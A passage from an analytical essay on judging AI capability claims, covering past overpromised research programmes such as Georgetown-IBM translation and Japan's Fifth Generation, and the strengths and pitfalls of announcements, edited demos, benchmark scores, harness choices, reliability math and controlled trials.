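In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might translate in important fields within five years, or perhaps three. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a program with a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Six rules chose between the equivalents and decided whether to swap neighbouring words. The stem "ugl", for example, could mean "angle" or "coal", so the program printed "angle" if the ending was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya".

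The rules looked only at adjacent words, and the sample contained no questions, negatives or sentences with more than one clause. Dostert thought scientific writing in general might need as many as 100 rules, according to Chemical & Engineering News (1954). His group gave up this way of coding within months of getting its first large grant in 1956.

By 1965 American agencies had spent $19.8 million on machine translation, by their own count. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, puts the true figure nearer $12 million or $13 million, because some of the total went on computer equipment and loosely related research. The agencies had asked for an independent review in 1963, and the committee concluded in the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) that no machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect". In one test, people who read unedited machine translations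 of physics papers were 21% slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When Georgetown had people correct its program's output, the work took slightly longer than translating from scratch. There was also little need for machine translation, since about 500 translators had registered for work with the government's employment service in Washington, which had no full-time vacancies for them.

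Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the committee that fully automatic translation would come some day, but that it required basic knowledge "that we simply don't have at the moment". He expected cheaper computers to make translation affordable once somebody had a method. He thought the field still lacked a way to make the machine understand the text. In 1954 a newspaper had reported that computers would eventually handle the sentence "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework." Translating "apron" correctly requires knowing where people park planes, which rules about word endings don't supply.

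The chairman of the committee, known as ALPAC, recommended spending up to $3 million a year on studying language with computers, even though ALPAC has a reputation for killing the field. He wanted the work done on a fairly large scale because small experiments had misled people.

Machine translation eventually worked when computers learned from translated text instead of following handwritten rules. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM had a computer estimate which English and French words tended to translate each other, using the Canadian parliament's records in both languages. Neural networks did much better from about 2014, and the inventors of the transformer first tested it on translation. These systems learned from more text and used more compute than any budget could have bought in 1954.

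Japan's Fifth Generation project also relied on rules. In 1982 the country's trade ministry began a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and converse. Early plans included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. The project cost about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million). Its engineers treated reasoning as logical deduction. Given that all birds have wings and that a robin is a bird, one processor would deduce that a robin has wings, while hundreds of others worked on other deductions.

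By 1992 the machines could make over 100 million deductions a second, which was within the range the planners had aimed for. But this speed didn't enable computers to hold a conversation, because somebody still had to write down the facts, and most everyday rules have exceptions that nobody thinks to list. Ordinary workstations had also become so fast that few customers wanted special machines, and the ministry ended up giving the software away. Anyone who measures progress towards AGI in FLOP could make the same mistake of treating speed as the main obstacle.

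*Artificial intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, 2023) describes how the Japanese project started an international race. The American entry was Strategic Computing, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 1983 to 1993. Its budget was a billion dollars, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to pay for better chips and software and let the uses emerge. But the agency's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress would pay only for something it could picture. DARPA therefore promised three military systems: an assistant for fighter pilots, a program for planning battles and a self-driving vehicle. Kahn thought it rather foolish to name the applications in advance, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

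The pilot's assistant was to combine five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written down by specialists. DARPA awarded two aircraft companies $22 million between them, and they agreed to cover half of the development costs. In a 1988 simulation, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and planned a new mission, but it took three hours to process 30 minutes of flight. The planners had expected this and were counting on faster computers. Those computers arrived as they had forecast, and speech recognition, their other technical worry, was improving, but the assistant still never reached working aircraft, as the Good Science Project recounts.

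The vehicle had a harder problem. DARPA wanted the eight-wheeled truck, which Martin Marietta built with a camera and a laser scanner, to cross open country by itself within ten years. In 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace, and two years later it reached about 20 kilometres an hour. But its software found the road largely by colour and brightness, so shadows, mud and changing light caused errors. Engineers could adjust the program for one set of conditions, but nobody had a general method for recognising a road. The engineers also had to spend much of their time preparing for the next public run, and *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) titles part of its chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

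DARPA ended the vehicle project at the end of the 1980s. Around that time Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network to steer a van by showing it what a human driver did. In 2005 DARPA held a 132-mile race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave desert, with a $2 million prize, and five vehicles finished.

Some of Strategic Computing's spending on chips and parallel computers produced useful results elsewhere, and Roland and Shiman found that even its veterans disagreed about its purpose and achievements, so calling it a plain failure would be too simple. Their evidence has gaps, as they never got full access to DARPA's records. DARPA commissioned their history and then withdrew its funding, partly because a new office director feared that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies.

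The Human Brain Project is the most recent of these cases. In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said that a detailed simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his project for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The project eventually spent about €600 million. The plan was to measure brain cells, turn the measurements into equations and run these on ever larger computers. But nobody had a map of the human brain's connections, or knew which biological details a simulation could leave out. Biologists had published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but they still couldn't simulate its behaviour faithfully.

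Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against the project in 2014, and Markram lost control of it in 2015. That year, he and his colleagues published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons, while a human brain has nearly three million times as many. The project turned to brain atlases and shared computing tools, which researchers still use, and ended in 2023 without producing the simulation that had attracted the money.

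### A method without much money

Neural networks had the opposite problem. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest was similar in design to one that LeCun trained in the late 1980s, but much larger. Hinton's group in Toronto trained it in about six days on two graphics cards that cost roughly $500 each.

It is tempting to conclude that a breakthrough needs only good ideas and $1,000, and that funders could have had it in 1990 if they had picked the right people. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Training the network took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A good workstation of 1989 could do perhaps a million arithmetic steps a second, so it would have needed

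5 × 10¹⁷ / 10⁶ = 5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 16,000 years.

A Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer that cost around $20 million, could do about 2.7 billion steps a second. A single training run would have taken six years of nonstop computing. Researchers usually need many runs to find settings that work.

The pictures would also have been a problem in 1990, when there was no web to collect them from. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began collecting photographs from the internet for ImageNet, and nearly 50,000 people working online helped to label them. Video-game players had paid for the development of graphics cards, and the steady shrinking of transistors under Moore's law had made the cards cheap. Hinton's group could do a great deal with very little money because other people had already spent billions for other reasons. More money followed once the method had worked, and within months Google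 bought the three researchers' new company for $44 million.

A generous funder in 1990 could still have helped by paying more people to improve the networks while they waited for hardware. This funding might have brought the result forward by a few years, but hardly by 20.

In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no money while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI. He wonders what DARPA might have achieved by backing networks instead. But the web ran on the internet, which DARPA was funding in the 1970s when Kahn helped design its basic rules.

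### Money and a method together

The Manhattan Project and Apollo, which are usually cited as proof that a government can buy a technical result, both started with far more knowledge than Dostert or Markram had.

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that a neutron could split a uranium atom. Within months, experiments in Paris and New York showed that each split released more than one new neutron. If two of these go on to split other atoms, the number of splits doubles with every generation, and after 80 generations it reaches

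2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴,

which is about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The whole sequence takes around a millionth of a second. Physicists in Britain concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible if somebody could separate enough of the rare form of uranium that splits easily. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction. Only then did the heaviest spending begin.

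The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. More than 80% of that went on the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. So most of the money paid for production by methods that had already worked on a small scale. The rest of the budget mattered because some plans failed. In 1944, tests showed that plutonium from the reactors would go off too early in the simple gun-like bomb the designers had planned. They switched to a harder design, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives, and tested it successfully a year later. A project with less money might have ended when the first design failed. Germany had able nuclear physicists but never built a working reactor, partly because it spent much less.

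Apollo was similar. When President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, people had known for centuries how to calculate the path. A Soviet probe had hit the Moon in 1959, a man had orbited the Earth the month before, and American engineers were already developing the engine that would lift the Moon rocket.

That engine also shows how money can make up for gaps in understanding. Its flame sometimes began to pulse so violently that it destroyed the engine, and no theory could reliably predict when. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to disturb the flame, changed the metal plate that sprayed in the fuel, and tried again. After about 2,000 full-size tests, they had a design in which the flame settled within a tenth of a second of being disturbed. They could solve the problem by trial and error because each test produced a clear result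 within seconds. The whole programme cost about $25 billion and finished five months before its deadline.

### Cancer and the three rules

After the first Moon landing, campaigners in the United States asked for a similar effort against cancer. Their newspaper advertisement in December 1969 called for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, as saying "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Two years later President Nixon signed an act that authorised about $1.6 billion over three years.

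No general cure came by 1976, and none has come since. Cancer is many diseases, and in 1971 nobody knew what made a healthy cell turn into a tumour. Researchers spent much of the early money on viruses, which cause only a minority of human cancers. That work did lead to the 1976 discovery that normal cells carry genes that can cause cancer when they go wrong, and some modern drugs act on such genes. The American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, largely because people smoke less. Progress was much faster where doctors already had a treatment they could improve. For childhood leukaemia, they tried new combinations of existing drugs in one trial after another, and survival rose from under 10% in the early 1960s to about 90%.

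Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to explain differences of this kind in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes* (2008). They compared vaccination, which research has improved enormously, with the teaching of reading, which it has not. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out the conditions under which they expected research to make quick progress on a social problem:

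1. The technology itself contains most of what links the problem to its solution. A vaccine works even in a badly run health system, but a reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the school.
2. People can judge the effects by criteria that hardly anyone disputes.
3. Research improves a standard technical core that already exists, rather than looking for one.

Sarewitz and Nelson thought that if a problem doesn't meet these conditions, funders should describe the research as exploration that might succeed only in the long term and has a considerable chance of failing.

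Early machine translation failed at least the last two tests. It had no core that worked on ordinary text, and the National Academy of Sciences complained that the government couldn't reliably measure translation quality. In 2002 IBM researchers published an automatic score that compares a program's output with human translations. The score was crude, but it let developers see within minutes whether a change had helped.

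Present AI does best on the third rule, because the transformer is a standard core that thousands of people are improving. How well AI does on the other rules depends on the task. A program that writes software contains nearly everything needed to produce the result, and tests can show whether the result works. An automated researcher meets these rules less reliably. If it proves theorems, a computer can check the proofs. If it is supposed to find new medicines, most of the steps from problem to solution happen outside it, in laboratories and clinical trials. And if it has to choose what to study, experts may disagree for years about whether it chose well. By these rules, investors can treat OpenAI's work on well-defined research tasks rather like Apollo, but the part of the promise that needs research taste is closer to the war on cancer.

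Sarewitz and Nelson wrote their three rules for social problems, and meeting all three does not guarantee that anyone can build the technology. Scientists have searched for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s, with a standard core, a clear test and billions of dollars, and have not found one. It can also be hard to tell whether a technology has the core that the third rule requires. In 1995, people could have argued either way about neural networks. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe the rules as a broad heuristic and propose a more formal version for screening technologies.

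### When the money goes

Disappointed funders have twice cut their support for AI sharply, in periods known as "AI winters". The first is usually associated with Sir James Lighthill, a British mathematician whom the Science Research Council asked to review the field. His 1973 report concluded that researchers had not come close to keeping their promises. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion". If a robot can choose between ten actions at every step, there are ten billion possible plans of ten steps, and each further step multiplies the number by ten. Programs that searched these plans worked in toy worlds of a few blocks but became hopelessly slow outside them.

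British funders then withdrew support from all but a few universities, and DARPA cut its spending on AI in the same decade. Some of the surviving work proved important. Researchers in Edinburgh developed logic programming, which Japan later chose as the basis of the Fifth Generation. Hinton was also in Edinburgh, writing a doctoral thesis on neural networks that his supervisor kept advising him to abandon. He could not find a suitable post in Britain afterwards and moved to California, so the cuts led Britain to lose one of the people who later made neural networks work.

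The second winter came in the late 1980s, after companies discovered that expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their designers hadn't foreseen. The market for computers designed to run them collapsed in 1987. In Germany, according to Hirsch-Kreinsen, many companies cut their AI research drastically and private funding for the new institutes ran out. Academic scientists continued with some government money and made fewer grand promises. They worked on learning methods based on probability and returned to neural networks, which had been out of fashion since the late 1960s. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, worked out why networks had trouble learning from long sequences. Google used the design he later developed with Jürgen Schmidhuber when it switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016.

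Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "winter" is a misleading word because AI is a bundle of techniques, several of which kept developing while money was short. He adds that the word suggests collapses return like seasons, which two examples can't establish. His point that work continued is well supported but easy to overstate, because nobody can list the discoveries that people who left the field would have made had they stayed.

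A collapse today might do more damage to the leading method. In 1991 a student could make progress on neural networks with an ordinary computer. Training the largest LLMs takes a data centre that costs billions, and a university can't keep one running on a research grant. Researchers with little money would probably turn to smaller models and cheaper methods, as they did before, and might find something better. But anything that depends on the largest training runs would have to wait.

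### What famous cases leave out

These cases don't give us a reliable base rate. People write books about the atomic bomb and the Moon landings because they succeeded spectacularly, and about the Fifth Generation project because it was such a disappointment. Hundreds of duller programmes delivered part of what they promised, a little late, and hardly anyone remembers them. Including them might make the record look better or worse.

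Hindsight also complicates the comparison, because Dostert's lack of a method is easier to see now than it was in 1954. At the time, he seemed to have what a careful investor would ask for, a small version that worked. But his program could translate its sentences only because its developers had written the vocabulary and rules to fit them. Fermi's reactor was a better sign in 1942 because it depended on physical properties of uranium that his team could not change to make the demonstration succeed.

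The label "failed" can also be temporary. People eventually reached several of these goals, long after the programmes had ended.

| Goal | Promise | When something like it arrived | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful machine translation | 1954: within three to five years | 2010s | Neural networks trained on millions of translated sentences |
| A computer that converses | 1982: within ten years | 2022 | LLMs |
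| Dictation with a vocabulary of over 10,000 words | 1983: within ten years | 1997 | Statistical models trained on recorded speech |
| A vehicle that crosses open country by itself | 1983: within ten years | 2005 | Laser scanners, satellite navigation and some machine learning |

The dates are approximate, since each depends on what counts as reaching the goal. On these figures, dictation took about 1.4 times as long as promised, the vehicle about twice as long, conversation four times and translation more than ten times. The table is biased towards success because it leaves out goals that nobody has reached, such as a faithful simulation of a human brain. It also leaves out promises kept on time.

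In each case the successful system relied at least partly on learning from data, and on computers far faster than any the original programme could buy. Gwern concludes in *ARPA and SCI* that it was too early for many of Strategic Computing's goals. Optimists about AI can fairly reply that it may no longer be too early, since all four programmes lacked data and compute, which today's companies have in abundance. That would be a good reason to expect shorter delays than in the past. But the Fifth Generation's engineers also thought they had the right method and needed only faster machines. The old cases therefore give more reason to doubt a date such as March 2028 than to doubt that anyone will ever build an automated researcher.

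## Check the evidence that the capability exists or is close

The reporters who watched Dostert's program translate Russian in 1954 could not tell that its developers had written the rules to fit the sentences. People judging AI claims today have a similar problem. They see an announcement, a video or a score, and have to work out how likely they would be to see the same thing if the system couldn't do what its makers claim.

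Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change your mind. Let E be the evidence, and let C now mean that the capability exists today. Then

odds of C after E = odds of C before E × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Evidence that a system has a capability is strong when a system without it would rarely produce the same evidence. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a company has built what it describes, which is odds of 1 to 4. If 90% of companies with such a system would announce it, but so would 60% of those that only hope to have one soon, an announcement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the probability to about 27%. Passing an outside test that 90% of working systems pass, but only 5% of others do, would by itself multiply the odds by 18 and raise the probability from 20% to about 82%.

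Here are the usual kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The company is willing to make the claim in public | Talk is cheap, and a plan can sound like a product |
| Staged demonstration | The system produced this result at least once, with whatever help it had | The makers choose the task and can cut out failures and help |
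| Developer's own benchmark score | The system does well on a fixed set of tasks, under conditions the developer chose | The model may have seen the answers, and the tasks may be faulty |
| Independent test | People outside the company get the result too | The test may measure something other than the promised task |
| Controlled trial | Using the system changes an outcome, such as how long work takes | The people and tasks may be unusual, and models go out of date |
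| Sustained use | The system is useful enough for people to keep using it | People behind the scenes may do some of the work, or the price may be below cost |

The order is only a rule of thumb. For example, an independent test of the promised task is better evidence than years of use on an easier task.

### Announcements

A company's announcement is some evidence because a company that lies to investors can end up in court, but some companies take that risk. In August and September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, announced three cases over allegedly false AI claims, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). One company had advertised that its AI trading signals were right 98% of the time, but the SEC says the company had no real trading platform and made no trades.

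Investors also bring cases. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites a count of 24 AI-related shareholder lawsuits in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. In one, a pension fund alleges that Apple promoted a smarter version of Siri before it had one that worked. The increase doesn't show that false claims are becoming more common, since shareholders usually sue after a share price falls.

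An announcement is most useful when it commits the company to a claim people can check. Readers can ask whether the system does the task now or the company expects it to later, and then how often it succeeds, how much it costs and how much human help it needs.

### Demonstrations

On 6 December 2023 Google published a video of its new model, Gemini. A person moved cups around, pointed at a map and held up a rubber duck, and Gemini seemed to watch and reply aloud in real time. *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google confirmed to the BBC that it had given Gemini still frames and typed prompts, not voice or video.

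The prompts also contained help that viewers didn't see. Gemini worked out what the duck was made of after someone typed that it squeaked when squeezed. It appeared to invent a game of guessing countries, but the prompt had already explained the game and given examples of a right and a wrong answer. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's blog, shows that Gemini recognised a game of rock, paper, scissors when it was given photographs of all three hand shapes together and a hint that this was a game. When it was given only the photograph of the fist, it described a person knocking on a wooden door.

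According to Fortune (2023), Google vice president Sissie Hsiao told a conference that the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real and Google had only shortened parts of it. But viewers were impressed because Gemini seemed to be watching and responding quickly, and it was doing neither. Google did publish Chen's explanation on the same day, but far more people watch a video than read a post about how it was made. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) reports that Google later agreed to remove the video from search results. The advertising watchdog closed its inquiry without ruling on whether the video was misleading.

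A demonstration is easier to judge with an unedited recording, the exact prompts and the number of failed attempts. It is better still if an outsider chooses the task on the day. Tesla's 2016 video of a car driving itself can be judged the same way.

Trying a product yourself isn't always enough either, as the case of the shopping app Nate suggests. Nate told customers that they could buy from any online shop with one tap, and that AI would choose the size, fill in the forms and pay. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center made the purchases by hand, and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". They also allege that he restricted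 access to the screen that displayed the rate and told employees it was a trade secret.

Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, adds that Saniger allegedly claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% and had staff prioritize investors' orders. If so, an investor who tested the app by buying a pair of shoes would have seen it work well. A better test would have been to ask for the records of a thousand randomly chosen orders and the company's wage bill. In 2022, before the charges, sources told reporters that people had handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's transactions during 2021, according to Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud*.

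These allegations remain unproven. Saniger pleaded not guilty, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported. In June 2026 the criminal case was still at an early stage, with a status conference due on 5 November, and no verdict has been reported. The SEC is also suing him. In another case, the former head of Kubient, an advertising company that the SEC accused of inventing results for its AI product, pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Nikola, which made electric trucks, agreed in 2021 to pay $125 million to settle claims over, among other things, a video that appeared to show a truck driving when it was rolling downhill. Nikola neither admitted nor denied the claims, so the settlement isn't a finding of fraud.

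### Benchmark scores

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, which makes it harder to showcase a single lucky success. Benchmarks can still have several kinds of problems, and OpenAI found most of them in its two audits of coding benchmarks in 2026.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. The model receives a description of the problem and the unfixed code. It then changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

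Some tests rejected correct answers. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for things nobody had asked for. In one case, the tests covered three separate faults, but the description mentioned only one.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would therefore score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

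Models also passed problems they should have failed. This can happen through contamination, when a model's training text includes the test's questions or answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only its identification number.

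OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but had withdrawn the advice by July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review, with a person making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249.

In eight months, the best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so the top model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes, while others contain requirements that a model could guess or remember. Coding models certainly improved over those months, but we can't tell from the score by how much.

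Independent testing doesn't remove these faults. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported its result honestly, but both organisations used the same tasks, including the broken ones.

A more basic weakness of many benchmarks is that their scores may not measure what their names suggest. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About half were meant to measure something with a vague or disputed definition, such as reasoning. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, it is easy to make too much of a small lead. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a model that scores 82% may be no better.

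### The software around the model

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of AI tests, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same benchmark on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores higher by using fewer moves. The foundation reports the best scores only on unpublished tasks, to make it harder for developers to train on the answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this policy for the earlier versions.

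The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. An LLM has no record of its last move unless the harness includes it in the next request. With the foundation's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew too long.

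ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning to "none", well above its best score with the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two changes raised an earlier model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. That model was GPT-5.6 Sol.

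Both of Astra's scores are genuine. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it is the same for every model. The other is a better guide to what customers can buy, because OpenAI uses those settings in its own products. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in a short time.

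ARC Prize calls this a major step forward but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Every game in the benchmark has fixed rules and a definite end, while a researcher may spend months finding out whether a question has an answer. Evidence for an automated researcher should include results on research tasks, obtained with the software and budget that customers will have.

### Reliability

Even a fair average score doesn't show whether you can depend on a system. Suppose a task has n steps, the system gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

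P = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this gives the 37% mentioned earlier. The formula also shows how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to one half:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. Removing nine out of ten mistakes therefore makes the manageable task about ten times as long. This is one reason a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate.

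Real steps are rarely independent, partly because some jobs are harder than others. Suppose a system gets every step right on half of its jobs and 98% of steps right on the rest. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes 100-step jobs about 57% of the time, because all its mistakes fall in the harder half. The formula is also too pessimistic if the system can correct itself. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine in ten mistakes will complete 100 steps about 90% of the time.

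Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models made more errors when their input contained their own earlier errors. Models that reasoned at length before each answer largely avoided this. So you can't calculate how well a system will do on long tasks from its accuracy on short ones. You have to test it on long tasks.

You also have to test a system more than once on each task to see how reliable it is. Suppose two systems each succeed in 80% of attempts. One always succeeds at the same 80% of tasks, while the other has an 80% chance at every task. If you ran every task ten times, the first would succeed all ten times on 80% of them, and the second on only about 11% (0.8¹⁰). The first is far more useful because you can learn which tasks to give it.

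Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured whether agents got the same result each time, coped with small changes in the instructions, and could tell when they were likely to be wrong. They also measured how much harm the agents' failures did. An average score doesn't show any of this. Across 14 models, reliability had improved only slightly while capability had risen a good deal. The study appeared in February, before Astra and the other models of autumn 2026, so its figures may be out of date, but results on its measures are still worth requesting from anyone selling an agent.

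### Trials and real work

A controlled trial compares the same kind of work with and without the system, assigning tasks to each group at random. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI.

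The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer). Users' reports that AI saves them time are therefore weak evidence that it does.

This result covered a small group of experts working on large projects they already knew, with models that are now very old, but it is often quoted as if it applied to AI in general. METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks, and reported the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. The uncertainty interval for each estimate included zero.

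In the new study, between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true gain may have been larger than the study measured. As people rely more on a tool, it also becomes harder to find participants willing to work without it. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered its data weak evidence of how much.

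The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do whole jobs. CAIS and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as designs, animations and data analysis. They gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%. The same models did very well on coding tests, so there was a wide gap between benchmark scores and performance on paid work in late 2025. These results don't measure what a model from late 2026 could do, so a newer run is needed to establish the present limit.

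If people keep using an AI system, the effects should be visible outside the company that sells it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who compared how much code programmers produced with how much software they released. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. If those steps don't speed up, much of the extra code never reaches users. A company that measures AI's success by lines of code will therefore overstate its gains.

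OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern relies partly on records of its agents at work, which are more informative than a demonstration. But OpenAI kept those records, and its staff chose which tasks to give the agents. The claim would be much stronger if outsiders picked tasks at random from the company's research and judged the results without knowing whether a person or an agent had produced them.

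### Questions to ask

1. Does the evidence concern the promised task, or only something similar?
2. Who chose the tasks, and could the system have seen the answers?
3. How many attempts failed, and does the system succeed again when someone repeats the same task?
4. What help did it have from people and other software, and what did that cost?
5. Has anyone outside the company checked both the result and the quality of the test?
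6. Compared with people working without the system, does more finished work reach users?

A bad answer to any of these questions weakens the evidence, but it doesn't show that the capability is impossible or even far away. The Decoder (2023) pointed out that Gemini did have the underlying abilities that Google's edited video called for. In December 2024, a year after the video, Google and OpenAI both released systems that could hold a spoken conversation about live video. When a demonstration turns out to be false, it makes sense to return to your earlier estimate of how likely the capability is, and to trust the company's next demonstration less.

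## Put a date and a probability on the claim

A good test shows what a system can do now. OpenAI promised its automated researcher for March 2028, so anyone judging that promise also has to estimate how much better the systems will be by then. The usual way is to measure progress so far and extrapolate from it.

### When a trend can be extended

Extending a trend line is reasonable if the measure means the same thing at both ends, if people know what has driven the progress and can keep supplying it, and if the obstacle doesn't change along the way.

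The first condition is hard to meet for AI. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, the way one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. A model that goes from 50% to 60% on a test may have improved more or less than one that goes from 80% to 90%. We can still forecast when a model will reach a given score, but a curve that bends upwards may only reflect the scale's design.

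The second condition concerns what companies can keep buying. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that the length of task AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' compute. A company that uses 2% of its compute for such training can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips, but a company that already uses half can at most double it.

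The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Processors kept getting faster until engineers could no longer lower the voltage, and the earlier trend didn't show when that would happen. With AI, the danger is measuring progress on tasks a computer can mark and assuming the same trend holds for tasks that need judgement.

### METR's time horizon

The trend people extrapolate most often is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a two-hour horizon usually spends much less than two hours on a two-hour task.

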